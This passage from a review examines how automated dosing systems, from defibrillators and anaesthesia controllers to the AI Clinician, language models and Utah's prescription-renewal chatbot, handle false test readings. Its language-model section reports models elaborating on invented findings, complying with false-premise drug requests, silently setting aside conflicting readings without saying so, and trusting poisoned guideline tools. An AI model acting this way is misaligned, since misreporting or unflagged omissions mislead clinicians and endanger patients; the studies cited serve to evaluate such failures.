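| PRAETORIAN | Lead in a vein or under the skin | About 10% | About 15% at 5 years |
| LEADR | Lead in a vein | 2.7% | 3.8% at 2 years |
| Extravascular pivotal study | Lead behind the breastbone | 9.8% | 17.5% at 3 years |
| Enlighten | Lead behind the breastbone | 7.1% | Not given |

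The LEADR figures from Sanders and colleagues are encouraging, but the trial followed only one model of lead, had no comparison group, and included several researchers who worked for the lead's manufacturer. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* gives a figure of 7% over four years with modern settings.

The extravascular device avoids putting a lead inside the heart, but its position creates another source of false readings. *Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up* describes the pivotal study, in which 51% of the episodes that led to inappropriate shocks came from P waves, the electrical signals of the atria. The lead lay close enough to the right atrium for the device to count them as beats. The manufacturer then added a program, Smart Sense, to recognise P waves. When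 researchers ran it on the study's recordings, it reduced the rate of inappropriate shocks by 29% without missing any additional dangerous rhythms.

Smart Sense did not eliminate the problem in ordinary use. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* reports 74 episodes with inappropriate shocks among 706 patients, nearly all of whom had the program switched on. P waves caused 23 of the episodes, and signals from outside the heart caused 30.

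### The MADIT-RIT trial

Doctors once programmed ICDs to treat fast rhythms almost immediately. MADIT-RIT tested whether the devices should wait longer or ignore the slower of these rhythms. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), a summary of the trial, describes 1,500 patients who had a high risk of dangerous rhythms but had never had VT or VF. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three settings:

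| Group | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 1 second |
| High-rate | Record only | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | Treat after 60 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |

Both new settings greatly reduced inappropriate treatment:

| Outcome | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
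|---|---|---|---|
| Any inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Inappropriate pacing | 17% | 2% | 3% |
| Inappropriate shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Any appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Appropriate shock | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Fainting | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Death | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Almost all of the benefit came from less pacing. The differences in inappropriate shocks were too small to distinguish from chance. Appropriate treatment also became less common, but fainting and deaths did not increase, so many of the rhythms that conventional settings treated would probably have stopped on their own.

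The high-rate group had a significantly lower risk of death than the conventional group (hazard ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85). The result for the delayed group was similar but uncertain (0.56, 0.30 to 1.02). The death rates correspond to about 34 deaths with conventional settings, 16 with high-rate settings and 21 with delayed settings. With so few deaths, the true effect could be much smaller than the estimate, and the American College of Cardiology describes the results as "hypothesis generating".

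Nobody has established why fewer patients died. Unnecessary pacing might do harm, for example by turning a harmless rhythm into a dangerous one. Older studies linked inappropriate shocks to a 1.5- to 2-fold increase in mortality, but sicker patients tend to have more fast rhythms of every kind, so their illness could explain at least part of that link. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* cites a later analysis of five trials, including MADIT-RIT, in which only a first appropriate shock was associated with a higher risk of death.

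Other trials support the case for waiting. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes ADVANCE III, which compared detection after 18 of 24 short intervals with detection after 30 of 40. At 200 beats a minute, detection takes 5.4 seconds with the first setting and 9 seconds with the second. The longer setting reduced inappropriate shocks and did not increase fainting. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* reports that in an earlier study, PREPARE, 9% of patients with less aggressive settings received a shock of any kind in the first year, compared with 17% of those with ordinary settings.

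These settings protect much less against a broken lead. The most common reason for inappropriate treatment in MADIT-RIT was a regular fast rhythm from above the ventricles, which often has a rate below 200 beats a minute and may end within a minute. Noise from a broken lead that reads as 400 beats a minute is above every threshold in the trial, and even in the delayed group the device would have waited only 2.5 seconds before treating it.

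### Programs that recognise lead noise

Manufacturers have automated some of what a cardiologist does with the two channels. One program, SecureSense, compares a fast rate on the near-field channel with the rate on the far-field channel. If the rates match, the device treats the rhythm. If only the near-field rate is fast, the program classifies the signal as noise and withholds the shock.

Beau, Greer and colleagues (2016), in *Performance of an ICD algorithm to detect lead noise*, played recordings from patients through a bench-top device that ran the program. The program recognised 231 of 238 recordings of sustained noise and all 853 recordings of VT or VF, with almost no delay. Cardiac Rhythm News' *New ICD algorithm could inhibit inappropriate therapy* adds that the program detected noise continuously in only 217 of the 238 noise recordings, so the device might eventually have given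 a shock in some of the others. The success rate for preventing shocks is therefore closer to 91% than 97%.

The program did less well with the variety of false signals in ordinary use. Welte, Strik and colleagues (2017), in *Multicenter investigation of an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator algorithm to detect oversensing*, followed 486 patients. SecureSense prevented 22 inappropriate treatments, 10 of them due to faulty leads and 12 to P waves. But it missed 15 other false episodes, which the devices classified as dangerous rhythms. P waves caused 11 and electrical surgical equipment caused 4. By that count, the program caught 22 of 37 false episodes, or about 59%, although a few patients accounted for all 15 that it missed. Unsurprisingly, it missed outside interference, because it looks for disagreement between two channels and the noise appears on both.

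The more serious risk is that the program withholds a necessary shock. If the far-field channel misses part of a real VF signal, its rate appears slow, and the mismatch looks like lead noise. *Mechanisms of Undersensing by a Noise Detection Algorithm That Utilizes Far‐Field Electrograms* (Koneru, Swerdlow and colleagues, 2017) describes five patients in whom SecureSense withheld appropriate treatment. Five cases can't establish how often this happens, but they show the limits of the bench test, which used recordings of VT and VF that doctors had induced under controlled conditions.

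Another approach is to warn patients about a failing lead and leave the shocks on. Medtronic's *Lead Integrity Alert* sounds an audible alarm, and the company tells patients to seek medical attention immediately because the alert "does not withhold therapy". The device will still treat real VF, but it may also respond to another burst of lead noise before the patient reaches a hospital.

Warnings seem to help. *Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks* compared patients with failed leads at one hospital. Three of 35 with an alert received inappropriate shocks, against 16 of 59 without one. Those 16 patients averaged 11 shocks each, compared with one each for the three with an alert. The study was small and not randomised, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. In *Towards eradication of inappropriate therapies for ICD lead failure*, clinicians who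 monitored patients remotely diagnosed 61 of 64 lead failures before any clinical complication. Remote monitoring was less successful in the study of the 422 failed leads, where 31 of 1,323 monitored patients still received inappropriate shocks.

### Dangerous rhythms that the device misses

An inappropriate shock is hard to overlook because the patient feels it and the device stores the trace. If the device misses a dangerous rhythm, the only sign may be a death that looks like the natural result of heart disease.

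*Failure to treat life threatening ventricular tachyarrhythmias* (2017) describes ten patients whose ICDs were working normally but did not treat VF in time. Five died, four needed shocks from an external defibrillator, and a delayed shock from the ICD saved the tenth. In nine of the ten, the VF did not meet the criteria doctors had programmed. Seven of those nine had settings that followed general recommendations, but no published trial had tested those settings on devices from the same manufacturer. Manufacturers use different methods to count beats, so a threshold that is safe on one company's devices may be unsafe on another's.

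The count can also be falsely low. Devices adjust their sensitivity automatically, and after a large signal they may adjust too slowly to detect the small ones that follow. *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, a review co-written by clinicians at Barts Heart Centre in London, explains that this can make VF appear slower than the programmed threshold. The device then counts a rate that needs no treatment while the patient's heart is not pumping. As with the falsely normal potassium result, a check for abnormal values would not flag this.

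In 2020, the Barts team found no missed rhythms in 849 patients. It later downloaded device data from 21 patients after their deaths and found that 6 had died without appropriate shocks. In another trial, the device responded unsatisfactorily in 6 of the 24 patients who died suddenly and had their devices checked. These proportions exaggerate the risk for the average patient, because doctors are more likely to check a device after a suspicious death. But the review also warns that most tests of detection programs use recordings from patients who survived, which makes the programs look more reliable than they are.

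### Anaesthesia and the brain-activity index

During general anaesthesia with propofol, a drug that causes unconsciousness, a closed-loop controller can adjust the infusion using electrical activity measured at the patient's forehead. A monitor converts this activity into an index from 0 to 100. Values near 100 are typical of someone awake, and the usual range for surgery is 40 to 60. If the target is 50 and the index rises to 65, the controller gives more propofol.

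Muscles in the forehead also produce electrical activity, and some of it has the same frequencies as the fast brain waves that raise the index. When a muscle-relaxing drug wears off, the index can rise even though the patient is just as deeply unconscious. If the controller responds with more propofol, the drug may quieten the muscles and bring the index down, so the response appears to have been correct. Muscle tension can also be an early sign that a patient is waking, so a controller can't ignore it.

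Ketamine, an anaesthetic that also relieves pain, is harder to deal with. It increases fast brain activity, so the index rises even though the patient has received more anaesthetic. Suppose ketamine adds 10 points to the index (an invented figure) and the target is 50. A controller with an integral term increases the propofol until the index returns to 50, but the patient is then as deeply anaesthetised as an index of 40 would indicate without ketamine. Propofol also lowers blood pressure, and if a second loop controls blood pressure, it may respond by giving a vasopressor.

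The usual defence is to measure signal quality. Monitors estimate how much of the signal is interference and how active the muscles are, and a controller can hold the infusion steady while quality is poor. This works fairly well for the noise from an electrical surgical knife, which is large and brief. It does not work for ketamine, because the signal is clean and comes from the brain. The anaesthetist who injected the ketamine knows why the index has risen, but someone has to enter that information into the controller, just as someone has to enter paracetamol use into an insulin pump.

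The opposite error, a falsely low reading, is more frightening. In experiments with volunteers who agreed to be paralysed while awake, muscle relaxants alone lowered the index to values typical of anaesthesia. A controller that received such a reading would reduce the propofol, and a paralysed patient who woke up could not move to show it.

Randomised trials of closed-loop anaesthesia have generally found that it keeps the index in range for more of the operation than manual control does. That is good evidence that the controllers work when the index is accurate. But as in the blood pressure trials, the signal that guides dosing is also the main measure of success, so a patient who received too much propofol because ketamine had raised the index would count as well controlled.

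Deliberately giving a controller false readings during surgery would be hard to justify, but researchers can do it in simulation. In *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials*, Simalatsar (2023) describes how computer models can generate large groups of virtual patients to test devices such as closed-loop anaesthesia pumps. Researchers could add the same muscle noise to thousands of simulated operations, though the results would depend on how realistically the model represented the patient and the noise.

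### Oxygen control and skin colour

Automatic oxygen controllers adjust the oxygen in the gas a patient breathes to keep a pulse oximeter's reading within a target range. Premature babies are among the main patients, because their oxygen levels can change many times an hour. Movement causes brief false readings, which the controller can partly filter out. An error that is harder to deal with comes from how an oximeter estimates oxygen from light passing through the skin.

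Manufacturers calibrate oximeters by comparing the light signal with blood samples from volunteers. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light, and oximeters read too high in some patients with darker skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests in hospital patients. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96% saturation, the true value was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. The study used recorded race in place of skin colour, and the two measurements could be several minutes apart, so it can't give the exact error for a particular skin tone.

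If an oximeter reads 3 percentage points too high and the loop has a target of 93%, the patient's true saturation stays at 90%. The whole error passes to the patient, as with the misplaced pressure transducer. No single reading looks odd, and the patient's earlier readings contain the same error. A nurse adjusting the oxygen by hand would make the same mistake, so bedside experience gives little protection. An arterial blood test would reveal the problem, but only if someone had a reason to order one.

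The controller could do more harm than the nurse because it keeps the reading close to 93%. A nurse who is worried about low oxygen may leave it at 97%, which gives some accidental protection to a patient whose oximeter reads too high. Subtracting 3 points for everyone with dark skin would be a poor solution because the error varies between people and many of them would get too much oxygen.

The FDA warned about the problem in 2021 and advised clinicians to rely on trends in the readings, where possible, instead of absolute cut-offs. A controller with a fixed target can't do this. The agency's 2013 guidance asked manufacturers to test oximeters on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. In January 2025 it published draft guidance recommending tests with many more participants and a wider range of measured skin tones. Better testing of new models would not correct the oximeters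 that hospitals already own.

### How long each system can wait

VF causes unconsciousness within seconds and can injure the brain within minutes, so a missed episode is much worse than an unnecessary shock. But an unnecessary shock is painful, and *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary therapy* notes that it can itself cause a dangerous rhythm. The same article proposes letting patients confirm through a phone app whether they need treatment. This could work only for rhythms that leave them conscious, and MADIT-RIT supports a longer wait for those same rhythms. At very high heart rates, a device has time to compare two channels but not to wait for a person's response.

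An anaesthesia controller can usually keep the propofol infusion rate steady for a minute while it checks the signal, because the drug already in the body keeps working. For a paralysed patient, giving too little propofol is generally a worse mistake than giving too much. But in a frail patient whose blood pressure is already low, too much may be the more immediate danger, so the controller should not respond to every doubtful reading by giving more.

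Whether it is safer to give too much oxygen or too little depends on the patient. A real fall in saturation needs a response within seconds to a minute or so, and a short period of extra oxygen does little harm to most adults. In very premature babies, trials have found more deaths with lower saturation targets and more cases of serious eye disease with higher ones, so a controller can't make up for a biased oximeter by always giving these babies extra oxygen. The bias lasts as long as the patient uses that oximeter, which leaves plenty of time to check for it with an arterial blood test.

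## Machine-learning and language-model systems that set treatment

Anyone who knows the formula in a blood pressure controller can calculate the dose that a false reading will produce. This is rarely possible with a system that learned to treat patients from medical records. Its designers choose the data and the goal, but training sets the numbers that turn inputs into a dose, and there may be billions of them. Testing such a system with odd values is the practical way to find out how it responds to them.

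Learned systems usually take many more inputs than a controller. An insulin pump's controller works mainly from one glucose signal, while a learned system may also receive kidney tests, heart rate, age and yesterday's results. A doctor uses much the same facts to judge whether a potassium of 6.4 mmol/L is believable, but a learned system does not necessarily use them this way. If its training rewarded it only for choosing doses associated with survival, it did not have to learn to recognize incorrect results.

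Medical records have many gaps because doctors don't order every test for every patient. Software that needs a number in every field fills a gap with the last result, an average or an estimate, and may then treat that value as if it had been measured. A missing result can also carry information about the patient. Doctors tend to order a lactate test, which can show that tissues are short of oxygen, when they are worried about a patient. A system can learn from this that patients without a lactate result are generally healthier, but this doesn't hold for a patient whose sample clotted on the way to the laboratory.

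Most learned systems still produce a dose when given an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in their training data, unless the designers add a separate program to detect such inputs.

### How the AI Clinician chose doses

The best-known machine-learning system for dosing is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Doctors still disagree about the right balance between the two treatments, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* gives this disagreement as the reason for building the system.

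*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the program works. The researchers divided the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston into four-hour blocks. For each block, the program assigned the patient to one of 750 states, or groups of patients with similar measurements, and then suggested doses of fluid and noradrenaline (another name for norepinephrine).

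The program chose the doses by reinforcement learning, a method that looks for the actions with the highest expected reward over time. Survival at 90 days earned a reward and death a penalty. Leaving out a small discount for later rewards, the value of a dose is

value of dose *a* in state *s* = Σ P(next state | *s*, *a*) × value of the next state,

where the sum covers every state the patient might be in four hours later. The program estimated the probabilities by counting what happened to past patients. Suppose one dose leads to a stable state worth 60 in 70% of cases and to a worse state worth −20 in the rest. Its value is 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 36. A second dose that gives even odds of the same two states is worth only 20, so the program recommends the first. (All these figures are invented.)

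A false reading affects treatment mainly by changing which state the program assigns to the patient. The program picks the state whose typical measurements are closest to the patient's own, based on the sum of squared differences across 48 variables. Suppose the 47 variables other than potassium give a total of 40 for state A and 44 for state B. The patient's true potassium equals A's average and is 1.5 standard deviations below B's, so it adds nothing to A's total and 2.25 to B's. The totals are then 40 and 46.25, so the patient belongs in A.

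If red cells burst in the tube and make the potassium read 2 standard deviations too high, the totals become 44 for A and 44.25 for B, and the patient stays in A with the same dose. If the reading is 4 standard deviations too high, the totals are 56 and 50.25, and the patient moves to B and gets B's dose, although the other 47 measurements haven't changed. A proportional controller's response would have grown gradually with the error, up to its cap, but here a moderate error has no effect and a somewhat larger one can change the treatment completely. The system also has no state for patients whose measurements make no sense, so it sets a dose even when a reading is impossible.

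The program averages repeated measurements within each four-hour block, which reduces the effect of brief artefacts. If a patient's pressure is 75 mmHg and a disconnected line reads zero for ten minutes, the average falls only to about 72. Averaging also hides brief real changes, since a collapse to 45 mmHg for ten minutes would lower the average only to about 74.

False readings in the training records could mislead the program as well. When a doctor recognises a false potassium result and ignores it, the record may show only a very high potassium level, no treatment and a patient who survived. Unless the researchers remove such cases, the program can learn that very high potassium is safe to leave untreated.

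### Were its recommendations safe?

The AI Clinician generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. According to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, patients survived most often when their actual doses were closest to the system's recommendations. Some readers took this as proof that the system's treatment was better. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, a review that appeared soon afterwards, concluded that such systems exceed the lifetime experience of human clinicians "by many-fold".

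That conclusion is much too strong. Nobody had treated a patient on the program's advice, and the comparison relied on doses that doctors chose for their own reasons. If the program recommends moderate doses for most patients, but dying patients often received extreme ones, their deaths make departures from the program's advice look harmful. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) warned in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that this kind of confounding can give misleading estimates of a policy's quality.

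Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment*, identified sudden changes in vasopressor dose as a major hazard of learned sepsis treatment. A patient's blood pressure can fall dangerously if the drug stops abruptly, or rise too high if the dose jumps. A policy that looks up a dose for each block separately does nothing to prevent such changes. The researchers redesigned their own learned model to limit them. This would also reduce the harm when a false reading moves a patient into a different state, but it would slow the response when the change is real.

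Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and compared how often the AI Clinician's recommendations and doctors' recorded decisions were hazardous. The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous recommendations for three of the four hazards, and the difference for the fourth was not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the reward to penalise hazardous doses and retrained the program. This made it safer without reducing its estimated performance.

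This suggests that dangerous choices came from doctors as well as the machine. But some of the researchers had built the AI Clinician, and the doctors may have had good reasons that the records don't show. The test also relied on the recorded measurements being correct, and a dose that is safe for a recorded pressure of 50 mmHg may be harmful if the real pressure was 80.

Learned policies can also treat more often than doctors do. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* found that doctors gave neither drug nor fluid about 25% of the time, and that every learned policy it tested chose this option less often. Waiting is often the right response to a doubtful reading, because it allows time for a second sample.

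An unusual recommendation might mean that the program has found a better treatment or that one of its inputs is wrong, and clinicians can't tell which from the dose alone. Telling them apart is especially hard in sepsis because, as *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* acknowledges, one could argue that there is no ground truth for the correct treatment.

### What language models do with invented findings

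Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, read and write text. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a 2026 review of artificial intelligence in clinical chemistry, contrasts them with earlier machine-learning systems, which usually take structured numbers or images and return a fixed kind of output. A language model's answer can change with the wording of the question. This flexibility is useful when a reading is false, because the model can write that the result looks wrong and include a request for another sample, which the AI Clinician could not do.

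In *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented blood test (such as "Serum Neurostatin"), physical sign or disease. They gave the cases to six language models and counted how often each one treated the invention as real and elaborated on it. The rate ranged from 50% to 82%, depending on the model and the instructions.

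Adding a one-paragraph warning to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty lowered the average rate at which the six models accepted invented details from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Reducing the randomness in the models' answers made no significant difference.

All six models are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and several generations have replaced it, so these rates are not reliable estimates for a system a hospital might install at the end of 2026.

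Success on invented tests also would not show that a model can detect a false reading on a real one. A model can identify "Serum Neurostatin" as an invention if it has information about which blood tests exist. A falsely high potassium result has a real name, a real unit and a value that some patients have, so a model can detect the error only by comparing the result with the rest of the case.

Language models can give wrong advice even when they have the relevant information. In *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues asked five models to write advice based on a false premise about two names for the same drug. The models had the information needed to recognize that the request made no sense, but they complied in up to 100% of cases. Results improved when the instructions explicitly allowed the models to refuse and prompted them to recall the facts first.

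Newer models can still make a related mistake. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on engineering problems whose figures contradicted one another. In several replies, the model set aside a conflicting gauge reading and solved the rest of the problem. A medical system that set aside a potassium result might be right to do so if the result was false. But if it didn't report doing so, nobody would take another sample, and a true emergency could go untreated.

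The experiment's design is worth copying. Each impossible problem had a "twin" with consistent figures, so the researchers could count how often a model rejected a sound problem. Without the twins, a model that rejected everything would have looked perfect. Patel's simulation had this weakness. The researchers also ran the problems with and without a warning.

### Why the existing tests leave a gap

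In some medical benchmarks, the model is told to look for mistakes. In the multilingual *MedErrBench* (2026), models are told that a clinical text contains at most one error, and they must mark and correct the faulty sentence if there is one. This measures proofreading, whereas a dosing system encounters a false result while choosing a dose, usually without any hint that something is wrong.

Other tests falsify the guideline rather than the laboratory results. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* gave models 500 invented hospital cases, each with an authentic guideline and an altered one, and asked which to trust. A model that trusted the altered guideline could calculate a harmful dose even from accurate laboratory results.

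How a test counts errors also matters. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. They graded the answers by severity, because a made-up reference and a made-up treatment protocol have very different consequences for a patient. A test of false laboratory values should likewise record the dose the model recommends. A model might restate a false potassium value without comment but recommend only a repeat test, or it might express doubt about the value and order insulin anyway.

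It is hard to find published experiments that give a current model a believable false value for a real test and then measure the treatment it chooses. Experiments that give the same cases to clinicians are also hard to find. Comparing GPT-4o's 53% with the 18 of 20 staff in Patel's simulation who missed the contaminated flush would mean little, because the staff had to infer a hidden fault from a stream of plausible numbers, while the model only had to know that a test didn't exist.

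### A voice assistant that adjusted insulin

Nayak and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial in 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust basal insulin. Half used a voice assistant on a smart speaker at home, which asked for their glucose readings and insulin use and told them how much insulin to take. The other half received ordinary care, in which patients often wait weeks for a clinician to change the dose.

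The voice group reached the optimal dose in a median of 15 days. The median in the ordinary-care group was more than 56 days, the full length of the trial. By the end, 13 of 16 people in the voice group had their glucose under control, compared with 4 of 16 in the ordinary-care group.

The result is only weak evidence of a language model's judgement, because the model handled the conversation while the insulin doses followed rules that clinicians had set. The system's response to a false reading is therefore easy to predict. Suppose a hypothetical rule adds 2 units whenever fasting glucose has been above target for three days. One reading spoiled by sugar on a finger would not change the dose, but a meter that always reads too high would raise it by 2 units every three days for as long as the readings stayed above target. A biased sensor affects an insulin pump in the same way.

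Speech recognition software can also mishear a number, though repeating the number back to the patient would catch many of these errors. A trial this small could easily miss such faults. Even if one user in ten had a serious problem, there would be a 19% chance that none of the 16 people in the voice group had one.

### Prescription renewal in Utah

Utah has gone further in letting software authorise treatment. In October 2025, the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company's software to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software can't start a new treatment or change an existing one. Healthesystems counts 192 drugs on the list of those it can renew, for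 conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression.

A patient confirms their identity, chooses a drug and answers questions about side effects and changes in health. The software checks the prescription in a national pharmacy database. It recommends renewal if it finds no problem and otherwise passes the case to a doctor.

This design avoids most individual dosing, and therefore many of the errors that affect insulin pumps. The software can't calculate the wrong dose from a false potassium result because it doesn't calculate doses and usually doesn't receive potassium results. But continuing the same dose is still a treatment decision, and it can be wrong if information is missing.

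The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that the pharmacy database may not include: kidney and liver tests, electrolytes such as potassium, blood pressure measured in a clinic, and new diagnoses that the patient doesn't mention. A doctor may also have stopped or changed a drug at a recent visit while the earlier prescription, which may be months old, remains active in the database. The original prescriber might not learn of the renewal, since Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the company leaves patients to tell their own doctors.

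To limit this risk, the agreement excluded controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The exclusion was incomplete because the list of permitted drugs included chlorthalidone, a diuretic (a drug that makes the body lose salt and water) that can lower potassium. The list also included the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can build up in patients with failing kidneys. In May 2026 the office proposed requiring a recent blood test on file for patients taking chlorthalidone, and current laboratory results before each release of the anticoagulants. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list.

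These checks are sensible, but they make the software depend on test results that may be wrong. If it requires a normal potassium before renewing a diuretic, a falsely normal result can allow a renewal that the true value would have blocked. The state requires the software to send a case to a doctor when information conflicts, which helps only if the false result conflicts with other information the software has.

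### How the renewals compare with a doctor's

Results from the pilot's first five months look fairly reassuring. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor, sometimes because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a confirmatory laboratory result. They considered 31% of the referrals too cautious.

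The software recommended about six or seven renewals per 100 requests that a doctor would have held back for more information. Under full automation, these could go straight to the pharmacy. Whether that rate is bad depends on how often doctors disagree with one another. According to State of Utah slides, reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other.

But the doctors judged each case from the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention new kidney disease, the software and the reviewer would both have approved the renewal, and the case would have counted as agreement. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and says the state has started an independent review.

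Doctronic's earlier evidence has the same weakness. In its proposal to the state, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, although the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. This agreement shows that the software often reaches the same answer as a clinician, but it doesn't show what either would do with a false test result.

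According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, but the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Because doctors were approving every renewal, neither finding can show how the software would perform alone.

The office's best argument is that patients also face risks without the pilot. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve a queue of renewals with little review of recent tests, and pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency 30-day supply without asking the prescriber. The memorandum also cites estimates that about 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. A patient who runs out of a blood pressure drug because the clinic is slow to reply may be worse off than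 one whose renewal was based on an incomplete record. However, the office concedes that past results matter most for patients with long-term illnesses, who are the patients the pilot serves.

### The dispute over who may approve it

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the service had gone live. In a letter dated 20 April 2026 (press reports place it in March), the board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. Its members argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that without one patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

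The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In the second phase, doctors would review prescriptions soon after the software issued them, and in the third, they would check only a random sample. Sources disagree about the size of the first phase. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives 250 prescriptions for each class of drug, while a second Healthesystems article gives 250 patients in total.

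The federal government may also have to approve the software. States license doctors, and the FDA regulates medical devices. Doctronic's executives consider their product part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the state. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that other medical experts think the FDA should regulate it as a device. Utah can't settle the dispute by agreement, because its waiver covers only state rules.

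In January the FDA declined to comment and said the issue was outside its purview. By July it had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. Whether the FDA intervenes matters for false readings because it asks manufacturers, in its guidance on closed-loop devices, to consider faulty inputs, and a product that isn't a device may never have to meet that guidance.

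In July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automatic renewals, but in October Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, still described doctors approving every renewal. The agreement's first 12 months would have ended late that month, and it allowed one extension of up to a year. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), published on 4 November, says that Utah kept the programme after dropping two drugs, but doesn't mention an extension.

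Utah has approved more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes August AI and Nolla Health. August AI is a second renewal service that can't change doses, while Nolla Health can start treatment for acne. Nolla's software scores a patient's skin from a face scan and chooses among eight creams and gels. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the software sends them, and for the next 400 patients weekly, after they are sent. After that, doctors check at least 10% a month. A badly lit scan could produce a false score, but the likely harm is dry or irritated skin, so acne is a reasonable condition to use for learning how such software fails.

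### Heart failure

ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million programme funded by the US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), aims to give software much more control by having it look after people with heart failure between appointments. Three companies are building competing versions and must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of receiving their contracts. The software should write and modify prescriptions, according to ARPA-H's earlier announcement, and connect to health records and wearable devices, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

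Individual dosing in heart failure depends heavily on potassium and kidney tests. Diuretics such as chlorthalidone can lower potassium, while spironolactone, which reduces deaths in some patients, can raise it, especially when the kidneys are failing. After a successful trial of spironolactone in 1999, doctors in Ontario prescribed it much more widely. Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004) found that hospital admissions for high potassium among patients with heart failure rose from 2.4 per 1,000 in 1994 to 11.0 in 2001. Raising doses efficiently without dependable potassium results could cause a similar rise in admissions.

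Suppose the software halves spironolactone when potassium is above 5.5 mmol/L and stops it above 6.0, as doctors commonly do. Burst red cells in the tube add 1.0 to every result in this example:

| True potassium (mmol/L) | Reading | Likely response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 5.8 | Halve spironolactone | Patient loses part of a useful treatment |
| 5.2 | 6.2 | Stop spironolactone | Patient loses all of it |
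| 3.0 | 4.0 | Continue or raise the diuretic | Low potassium may fall further |

The error in the last row is the most dangerous because the reading looks healthy. Kidney results from the same tube would not reveal the error, since the patient's kidneys may be working normally. If the tube came from the wrong patient, the kidney results would also be wrong.

A closed loop in intensive care gets a new reading within seconds or minutes. A patient at home may not have another blood test for weeks, so one false result could set the dose for all that time. But few dosing decisions for patients at home are urgent, so software, unlike a defibrillator, could request a second sample before changing most doses.

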